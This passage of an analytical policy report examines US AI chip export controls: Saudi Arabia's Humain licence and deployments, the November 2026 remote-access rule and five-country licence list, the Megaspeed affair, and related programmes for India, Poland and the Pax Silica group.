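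The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic AI Partnership. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the partnership's subjects, including the supply of advanced chips, the construction of data centres and investment between the two countries. It presents Saudi Arabia as having enough land and energy to serve customers around the world. It gives no quantities, dates or security terms, although Bloomberg's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) had reported that the United States would look favourably on a negotiated volume of chips.

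The partnership did not itself authorise exports, so Humain still needed a licence. On the same day, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, as it did for G42. In H100-equivalents, this is

$$\frac{35{,}000 \times 59{,}900}{15{,}825} \approx 132{,}000$$

where 59,900 is the approximate TPP of a GB300 and 15,825 that of an H100.

The licensed quantity exceeded the country allocation under the tier rule. But if BIS had approved Humain as a national validated end user, the company could have installed up to 170,000 H100-equivalents by the second quarter of 2026 under the rule's published conditions, enough to cover the licensed quantity.

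That day Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, and the licence covered less than 6% of that number. The comparison is slightly misleading because Humain also planned data centres in the United States, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, and chips installed there need no export licence.

Humain's approval carried the same unpublished security and reporting conditions as G42's. The Commerce Department wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the details were not final when it announced the approval. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the government to publish the conditions.

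In the AGSI analysis, Robert Mogielnicki asked whether the two governments had privately agreed a longer schedule of exports, or whether the United States had kept the first quantity small to preserve its leverage. Both could be true. A series of small licences would let American officials check Humain's conduct before each new shipment.

### What has arrived and what is running

Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia chips at the end of December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). By August 2026 it was also using AMD's MI355X chips in Saudi Arabia to serve customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

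The most precise public figure for Nvidia chips in operation is much smaller than the announced figures. Humain's Nvidia-based cloud service had 1.1 megawatts of working capacity when it launched on 1 September 2026, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). Humain expects its next 14 megawatts to hold about 6,000 chips of the same kind, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.1 megawatts would power fewer than 500 of the 35,000 chips Humain could buy. This estimate excludes the AMD systems and any chips that Humain runs for particular customers outside the cloud service.

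In October Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), relaying figures from The National, breaks it down as follows:

| Part of the plan | Megawatts | Chips | Target |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Blackwell B300s | 14 | 6,000 | From late 2026 |
| Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer | 50 | About 15,000 | June 2027 |
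| Vera Rubin chips for Humain's cloud | 20 | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 |

(The National gave about 21,000 for the two groups of Vera Rubin chips together; the table divides them in proportion to power.)

Humain did not say whether this capacity was additional to its earlier targets, but part of it appears not to be. In September the company had said its cloud would grow from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027. That increase of 34 megawatts equals the sum of the 14 and 20 megawatts in the table. The 50 megawatts for the American customer appear to be new.

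The plan may also require another licence, because it could exceed what BIS approved in November 2025. It would bring the total to about 45,000 chips, including the first 18,000 GB300s. Each Vera Rubin chip should count as more than one GB300, since Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. However, BIS could have approved more chips since November 2025 without announcing it, and the American customer could apply for its own licence.

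For now, money and electricity seem to limit Humain more than its licence does. On 8 November 2026 a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Up to $293 million will pay for chips using about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The rest will pay for substations and power lines that could supply up to a gigawatt. The 35,000 licensed GB300s would need only about 80 megawatts, at 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

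Humain still aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

### Pledges and money spent

Saudi Arabia's largest offer was investment in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the May visit put the commitment at $600 billion, and in November the crown prince raised it to almost $1 trillion. The November fact sheet does not give a deadline.

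The pledge is hard to take at face value. The PIF, the most obvious source of the money, had about $900 billion in total, according to Hancock, and has told its companies to rely less on the state. Humain was trying to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its domestic data centres. The White House included defence deals in the original $600 billion announcement, although buying weapons is not investment in the usual sense.

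One public AI-related payment is Humain's $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. That is 0.3% of a trillion dollars. The PIF has also disclosed a SpaceX stake worth $26 billion, but it may have paid much less for the shares. Other Saudi investors have spent money in the United States, but nobody has published a reliable total that separates new investment from existing holdings.

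Plans to build American data centres are closer to what the UAE offered. The May fact sheet mentions a $20 billion plan by DataVolt, a Saudi company, for data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. Humain also planned to expand there. But both were company plans, and neither the November fact sheet nor the joint statement commits the kingdom to match its data centres at home with others in the United States.

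Saudi Arabia also offered to buy American hardware. The crown prince expected to spend around $50 billion on chips in the short term, according to TechChannel News. This is more credible than the $1 trillion figure because Humain needs the chips, but the $293 million loan is less than 1% of the financing required.

### How the terms differ from the Emirati ones

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
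| Main company | Humain, owned by the PIF and the state oil company Aramco | G42, chaired by the national security adviser |
| Record with Chinese suppliers | Humain promised not to buy from Huawei | G42 had Huawei equipment and promised to remove it |
| Matching data centres in the United States | No published government commitment | Government commitment |
| Division of chips between local and American companies | None published | Reported as 20% and 80% |
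| Licence for the main company in late 2026 | Required | Not required until April 2027 |
| Licence for large American cloud companies | Required | Not required for those on BIS's list |

Humain's security record was simpler than G42's because Humain was new and had no Chinese equipment to remove. Its first known licence also let it buy chips directly, whereas G42 had first used chips controlled by Microsoft.

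American companies still have a large role in the kingdom. Amazon and Humain plan to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, including Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Humain announced a site of more than 500 megawatts with xAI in *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*. xAI was to help launch the first 18,000 GB300s and train future versions of its Grok model. Amazon also planned to open a separate Saudi cloud project in 2026, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

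These announcements do not make clear who will own each group of chips, or who could switch them off. Al Majalla wrote that American companies manage the Gulf data centres, but Humain runs its own cloud service. The US government can give orders to Amazon, an American company, where Amazon operates the chips, but where Humain operates them, the government has to rely mainly on the licence conditions and on Humain's wish for more chips.

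BIS cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran as a reason for the country's better export status in 2026, so that status does not show that its data centres were more secure than Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia had signed a defence agreement with the United States in November 2025 but had not received the same export status.

Mohammed Soliman, who expected G42's contracts to survive the turmoil at Nvidia, thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Amin wants to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A listing would require the company to disclose more about its business, but the state would still control it if the PIF and Aramco kept most of the shares. Until its status changes, Humain is more vulnerable than G42 to a change in the US government's attitude.

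### Saudi ties to China

Amin's promise about Huawei covers only part of the American concern, because it comes from Humain and other Saudi companies can still work with Chinese suppliers. Aramco, which owns 49% of Humain according to Nexithon Technologies, has spoken openly about using AI models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fortune reported that Saudi Arabia also has agreements with China on transferring defence technology.

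Aramco's use of DeepSeek is probably less worrying than the defence agreements. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a Saudi company can run them on its own computers without sending American technology to China. The defence agreements, however, could bring Chinese engineers into contact with Saudi organisations that use American chips. Strict access rules at the data centres would reduce that risk, and officials reportedly discussed them, but the final terms are secret.

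The White House replies that the AI memorandum protects American technology from foreign influence. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore says the agreements with both Gulf countries contain terms against diversion to foreign adversaries. Neither statement addresses whether Humain may rent chips to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access now requires a licence for large rentals of that kind, regardless of Humain's contract.

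### Surveillance and human rights

Human rights groups objected to American computing projects in Saudi Arabia before Humain existed. In 2021 Access Now, Human Rights Watch and other organisations asked Google to halt plans for a cloud region in the kingdom because they feared the government would use it to access people's data. The groups had reason to distrust the government. American prosecutors had charged two former Twitter employees with passing information about critics to Saudi officials, and a jury convicted one of them in 2022. That year a Saudi court also sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison over her posts on Twitter. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and the authorities released her in 2025.

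The UAE faces similar criticism. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app with links to G42, for spying. ToTok's makers denied it.

The two governments have answered some of the wider criticism. In 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released its assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Saudi government completely rejected the assessment. When a reporter raised the killing at the White House in November 2025, Trump said that the crown prince "knew nothing about it", and the crown prince called the killing a huge mistake.

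Neither the White House fact sheet nor the *Joint Statement* mentions human rights or surveillance. According to Ismail, Humain presents local data centres as a way to protect privacy. Local hosting can protect Saudi data from foreign governments, but it does nothing to protect citizens from surveillance by the Saudi government. One of the cloud's first customers was the Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Those are ordinary government tasks, but the government could also use the same chips to search private messages.

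Surveillance on that scale would need few chips. Suppose a government wanted a language model with 10 billion weights to read everything that 35 million people wrote or said on the phone. If each person produced 15,000 word fragments a day, the model would have to perform about $10^{22}$ operations a day, at two operations per weight for each fragment. An H100 running at a fifth of its 8-bit speed performs about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day, so about 300 of them could process the messages, though collecting the messages would be harder.

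A limit on quantity is therefore a poor safeguard against surveillance, and the tier rule's exemption for small orders would have allowed 1,700 H100s a year. The rule's human-rights conditions for validated end users, which covered unlawful surveillance, were more relevant. Humain would probably have had to accept those conditions, because it could not have imported its 132,000 H100-equivalents under the country allocation, even with full assurances.

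The conditions had serious weaknesses. BIS had not defined unlawful surveillance, and Saudi law gives the authorities broad powers, so Humain could have argued that most official requests were lawful. But the conditions were public, and human rights groups could have cited them when asking BIS to withdraw a company's status. Humain's licence may contain similar terms, and BIS's general policy since 2020 has been to consider human rights when it reviews most licence applications. BIS will have another chance to do so when Humain applies for more chips, but it will have no such review for G42 until the company's exemption expires in April 2027.

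## The November 2026 rule and its five-country licence list

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed little for Saudi Arabia, whose companies still need licences for advanced AI chips, but it changed much more for Singapore and Malaysia. Before the rule, a locally owned cloud company in either country could buy H100s without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. It now needs a licence to buy the chips, and another to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China.

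The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, with public comments accepted until 19 January 2027. BIS repealed the country tiers in the same document.

### Licences by destination

The rule restores the 2023 licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia. It also keeps the licence requirement for recipients in the UAE that BIS has not approved.

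BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the 2023 requirement had not covered. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these countries or to transfer them within one. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) described the secretary's discretion as wide.

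A seller needs no licence under the five-country list if the recipient, or the recipient's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the recipient can be either the company that takes final delivery or the end user, and the seller must report the transaction. The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

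BIS's summary of this exclusion is loosely worded. Read literally, it covers a California subsidiary even if the parent is Malaysian. A Chinese parent would still trigger the 2023 headquarters test.

The list also affects companies that design chips. When the designer is in a country that needs a licence, the rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. For example, a Singapore start-up with an advanced chip for cameras may find it harder to have it made in Taiwan.

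### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. BIS's old position was that such remote use is not an export. The new rule largely works around this by controlling the chips according to how the data centre uses them.

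A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company also counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. If a data centre starts providing that much after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get the licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

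The control applies in every country, which is one reason the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach matters. Under the narrower 2023 version, BIS would generally have had no jurisdiction over Taiwanese-made chips shipped directly to a Norwegian data centre with Chinese tenants. BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content.

The threshold is low:

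$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}825} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

This amount, 758 H100s, is less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year as small orders under the tier rule. These chips would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, by the formula used earlier for training time. BIS was therefore controlling much more than the training of leading models. It wrote that it was also concerned about Chinese companies running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

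BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. It is less clear whether BIS also adds up the computing power provided to different customers. Its introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while the law firm Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for public comments.

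BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. The exemption covers a large and ordinary use of AI, but its limits will be hard to enforce, because a retailer can use the same chips for recommendations one week and to train a language model the next, and the provider it rents from may not be able to tell.

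Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That wording may reflect a legal difficulty, because there is no obvious new export to license if the chips are already in place and the customer stays the same. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

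Congress could settle part of this with a bill that, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, has passed the House and would let BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties. Without such a law, BIS has to rely on its authority over the chips. The Carnegie Endowment thought this authority let BIS restrict foreign cloud services through conditions on export licences.

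Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres inside the United States. The new control covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese companies probably preferred to rent in other countries anyway, because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily at home.

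### A Malaysian operator with American and Chinese customers

Suppose a Malaysian company runs two linked data centres in Johor. An American software company rents 3,000 H100s there. A Chinese AI developer has rented 900 since before the rule, 500 at one site and 400 at the other. The Chinese developer's share comes to 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February. If the sites were not linked, the developer's share would be counted separately as 7.9 million TPP at one and 6.3 million at the other, and the operator would not need a licence for either.

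The American customer now wants 1,000 GB300s. If it buys the chips and installs them in the operator's building, it is the recipient and the exclusion applies. If the operator buys the chips and rents them to the customer, a Malaysian company takes delivery and would probably need a licence, unless BIS accepts the American tenant as the end user.

The Chinese rental complicates both options because the control, as BIS worded it, depends on whom the data centre serves, not on who uses the particular chips. As long as the Chinese developer is above the threshold, a supplier that knows this would apparently need a licence even for GB300s that only the American company will use.

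| Action | Licence under the five-country list? | Licence under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|---|
| American customer installs its own GB300s | No, but the seller must report | Apparently yes, while the Chinese rental is above the threshold |
| Operator buys GB300s for the American customer | Probably | Apparently yes, while the Chinese rental is above the threshold |
| Operator continues to rent 900 H100s to the Chinese developer | No new shipment | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
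| Operator reduces that rental to 700 H100s | No new shipment | No |
| Operator rents 2,000 existing H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No new shipment | No |

The operator therefore has a strong reason to reduce or end the Chinese rental, even if BIS might have approved it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider using separate computers for customers from China and the other restricted countries.

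### Why BIS named these five countries

BIS gave the same reason for all five countries, the danger that chips would be diverted from them. It called this danger "higher-than-normal" in one passage of the introduction and "unacceptable" in another.

The public evidence is much better for some countries than for others. Singapore and Malaysia appear in several of the largest alleged smuggling cases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified transshipment through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities as two of the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September. In November, Yang (2026) reported on records of such university purchases in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

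On 23 November BIS moved to put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diversion. None was in Brazil. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports none in Indonesia either, although one of those listed in Malaysia has "PT" in its name, the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian company.

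Brazil's place on the list is the hardest to explain. It had plans for very large data centres, so BIS may have worried that Chinese companies would rent or buy chips there. But India had large plans too and is not on the list. Neither is Japan, despite the reports of smuggling and Chinese rentals there. Good relations with Washington may not explain why BIS left out India and Japan, since the list includes Thailand, an American treaty ally, and Singapore, a close security partner.

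It is also unclear who chose the countries. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### The Megaspeed affair

The rule appeared during a scandal about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian data centres seemed to hold far fewer chips than it had imported. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

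The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the American government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

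Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in 2025. News organisations reported that American officials suspected her of spying for China. Reuters could not verify this, and the Chinese government rejects it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang less than two weeks later, and within hours the Commerce Department posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

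Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also said the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, although a company can reasonably drop a customer without proof of guilt. On 12 November Megaspeed said it was looking into its chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

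The government has not publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. Bot Mutiny points out that the blacklisting rule cites only a risk. Sellers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything the export regulations cover, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

The affair probably affected the timing of the rule more than its main idea. BIS had already asked for comments on remote access in 2023, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called the rule "long-awaited". But BIS released it within days of Jensen Huang's resignation, when the administration expected close questioning from Congress and President Trump was about to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar,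 welcomed the rule as "an important step".

Megaspeed also illustrates the gap the five-country list is meant to close. A Singapore company could generally import chips into Malaysia without a licence, so investigators had to look into Megaspeed's ownership after the deliveries. BIS can now examine a company before it imports anything. The country list also covers any successor that a company on the Entity List might set up in the same five countries, which the Entity List would not cover until officials identified it.

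### Singapore's response

Singapore's reaction was far milder than Poland's reaction to the tiers. On 16 November a government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

The next day, the two ministries responsible for trade and digital development said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports their statement, which also explained the exclusion for American companies. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, was at a conference in San Francisco that day. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for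 legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that she wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

Singapore was in a weaker position to object than Poland because its police were already investigating Megaspeed. They had found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. Singapore has since barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and the government has agreed to keep discussing the case with the United States.

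American cloud companies account for much of Southeast Asia's data-centre construction and can still import chips without a licence. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, therefore seems to overstate the threat in writing that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. The danger is greater for local operators, especially those that built for Chinese tenants. Experts also told CNA, in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), that the restrictions could damage reputations in the region. A Singapore bank, for example, might now see a local cloud provider as a risk.

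### How the list differs from the second tier

All five countries had been in the second tier, so BIS has in effect restored part of the tier system it abandoned, for a small group and on different terms.

| | Second tier, January 2025 | Five-country list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | About 150 | Five, with power to add more |
| National limit | About 50,000 H100s over three years under ordinary licences | None announced |
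| Small orders | No licence for up to 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | Licence |
| BIS's starting point for an application | Approval up to the limit, then denial | None given in the rule's introduction |
| American cloud companies | With universal status, at most 7% of their computing power in one country | No licence and no limit, but monthly reports |
| French or Japanese cloud companies | With universal status, the same 7% limit | Licence |
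| Local company building in France | Licence | No licence under the list |

The new terms could be more generous for Malaysia as a whole. Oracle, for example, can now expand there without a 7% limit. BIS could also license more than 50,000 H100s for Malaysian companies.

The November 2026 rule is formally stricter for small buyers than the tier rule was. Under the tier rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s by signing a certification, but now its supplier has to apply for a licence. The effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. If BIS presumes approval, as the 2023 rule did for most Gulf buyers, legitimate buyers will mainly face delay.

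The biggest difference from the tier rule is that the new rule favours American companies. The tier rule put American and French cloud companies under the same limits in Malaysia. The new rule lets the American company import chips without a licence but requires one for the French company, even though BIS had considered France trustworthy enough for the first tier. Security may justify some of this preference, because American authorities can investigate an American company more easily. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over every foreign competitor in five growing markets.

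### Doubts about selection and enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised questions about how the government chose the countries, whether it could enforce the rule and what compliance would cost.

A licence requirement that covers only five countries is easy to avoid. A smuggler who loses access to Malaysia can set up a company in the Philippines, which is not on the list and had no licence requirement under the 2023 rule. The second tier left fewer such gaps because it covered almost every country outside the first tier. BIS can add countries to the list, but it would have to notice the new route first. Until then, legitimate data-centre companies would also have a reason to move to unlisted countries, where they would not need a licence.

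BIS also has few people in the region to check what happens to chips after delivery, so the rule leaves much of the checking to chip sellers and data centres. They must investigate whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A large cloud company can do this, but a small operator may struggle to trace ownership through a chain of holding companies, and it loses revenue if it finds a reason to turn a customer away.

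A Chinese company could also evade the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would need a licence. It could not easily combine 7,000 chips in ten places to train one large model, but it could run finished models on them for its customers. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training models more than using them.

BIS has tried to make foreign governments help with enforcement. It warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia and Singapore trade heavily with the United States, so the threat gives them a reason to inspect data centres themselves. BIS did not define "tolerate", so a government that investigates a company but finds too little evidence to charge anyone, as Singapore's police did with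 Alice Huang, cannot be sure whether BIS would say it tolerates evasion.

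## What other countries received after the tiers

Poland and India, which had both been unhappy with the second tier, could buy H100s without a licence again from May 2025. They did not have to bargain for this because BIS had returned to the 2023 rules, which did not cover them. In November 2026, BIS also left both countries off its five-country list. The United States bargained over chips mainly with governments whose companies still needed licences, such as those in the Gulf. Its published agreements with India and Poland are mostly about other things and do not include a promise of a specific number of chips.

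### GPUs in India's trade deal

On 7 February 2026, India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. According to the *United States-India Joint Statement* (India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, 2026), they will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other goods for data centres. India intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, coking coal and technology over five years, and both governments will cooperate on export controls. The framework also eases India's import rules for information and communications equipment, as Aryan (2026) reported in *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*.

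The clause on GPUs reads like a sales target. It gives India no licence or quota, neither of which India needed. American officials had wanted to cap India's purchases in January 2025, but thirteen months later they wanted the country to buy more.

India made concessions in the same negotiation, but they are hard to count as an exchange for chips. President Trump had put a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it as punishment for buying Russian oil. He removed that half after India agreed to shift its oil purchases to the United States and Venezuela, according to The News' *Interim trade framework released as India, US restart broader bilateral trade talks*. American companies could already sell India as many chips as they liked, so India made the concessions mainly to get tariff relief.

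The largest plans in India are private. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI lists it as planned for 2027 and estimates from its power capacity that it would hold about 450,000 GB200s, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. That is 22 times the old country allocation. Google announced a one-gigawatt site in Visakhapatnam in October 2025. If that site delivered as much computing power per watt as Reliance's, Google would have needed nearly 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay under the 7% limit for universal validated end users.

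Both companies may build less than planned or finish late. But their plans are evidence against the Takshashila Institution's conclusion that Indian companies could have got all the chips they needed even under the tier rule. With national validated status, Reliance could have installed up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, less than a third of what it wants to install in Jamnagar.

### Poland's gigafactory bid

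In January 2025 Poland was using less than a tenth of its chip limit, so its complaint was mostly about status. Eighteen months later the Polish government was pursuing a project that could have used the whole limit.

In July 2026 Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, signed an agreement to join the EU's joint procurement of AI "gigafactories", large computing centres with public backing. The EU plans seven, and Poland is a candidate to host one. The investment could exceed 10 billion zloty (€2.3 billion), according to Notes from Poland's *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory* (2026). Half of that would buy about 50,000 H100 chips at their early 2025 price of about $25,000 each. If Poland had won a gigafactory under the tier rule, it would have needed either government assurances or a validated operator to build much else.

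The Polish government's *Joint Statement on the Strategic Dialogue* (2026), dated 30 April, covers talks with Washington on defence, natural gas, nuclear energy and a new framework on critical minerals. It does not mention AI or chips. The closest it comes is a shared wish to reduce "dependency on high-risk vendors" in sensitive sectors, a phrase that governments often use for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The United States also supported Poland's bid for permanent membership of the G20, which may have done more to restore Polish pride than a larger chip allocation would have.

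Washington still ranks its allies, though less formally. In *American-British Trade and Technology Partnership*, a paper for the Polish institute PISM, Biskup and Markiewicz (2025) argue that two agreements signed in 2025 made the United Kingdom America's closest partner in innovation, and that this might limit the EU's influence. Britain's status does not make it harder for a Polish company to buy chips, whereas the tiers would have required that company to get a licence.

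### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has also created two channels that are open to many countries. The first is the American AI Exports Program, a sales programme that President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. American companies apply to it, and foreign governments can buy what it offers without negotiating a treaty or a compute deal.

Companies first form a consortium that can supply a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to use AI. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists chips and servers, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors as parts of the package. The consortium then asks the Commerce Department to designate the package. If the department agrees, American officials will present it abroad as a standing package, according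 to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A consortium can therefore have its package designated before it has found a buyer.

Designation may bring priority in export licensing, support from American diplomats and a referral to federal agencies that finance exports, according to Pillsbury (2026). The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology.

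The U.S. Department of Commerce accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has approved any packages since.

The benefits would vary considerably between buyers. Kenya does not need a licence for H100s, so faster licensing would not help it, but American financing could. Jordan needs a licence and might gain from both. William Kimmitt, who runs the programme, spoke of exporting American AI "to allies around the world" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much effort officials will make for poor countries that are not allies.

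A single American package is also close to the opposite of what the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends. The report advises developing countries to buy models and cloud services from several countries, and to make sure they can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Its examples are the instant-payment networks UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, which many competing banks and apps share. A government could buy an American package on these terms if the contract let it replace the models or the cloud service, but a small ministry with few engineers would find such a contract hard to negotiate.

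### Pax Silica

The second channel is Pax Silica, a group of countries that the US State Department brought together to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Israel, the UAE and Australia took part in the launch on 12 December 2025, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. India joined in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. Ten more countries signed the founding declaration on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission signed it for the EU the same day, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The EU's signature is Poland's clearest connection to the group.

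By then Pax Silica had 24 members. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of them, including the EU. Of the other 20, ten had been in the first tier and ten in the second, which included Argentina, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Qatar. None of the 21 is in Africa or is a low-income country. The World Bank found that the signatories share strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States, which a poor country cannot easily build to qualify.

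Members commit to reliable supply chains and trustworthy technology. In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In return, the State Department has offered help such as faster handling of AI-related cargo that members ship through Panama. Jacob Helberg, the official who leads the initiative, has also announced a consortium of investors.

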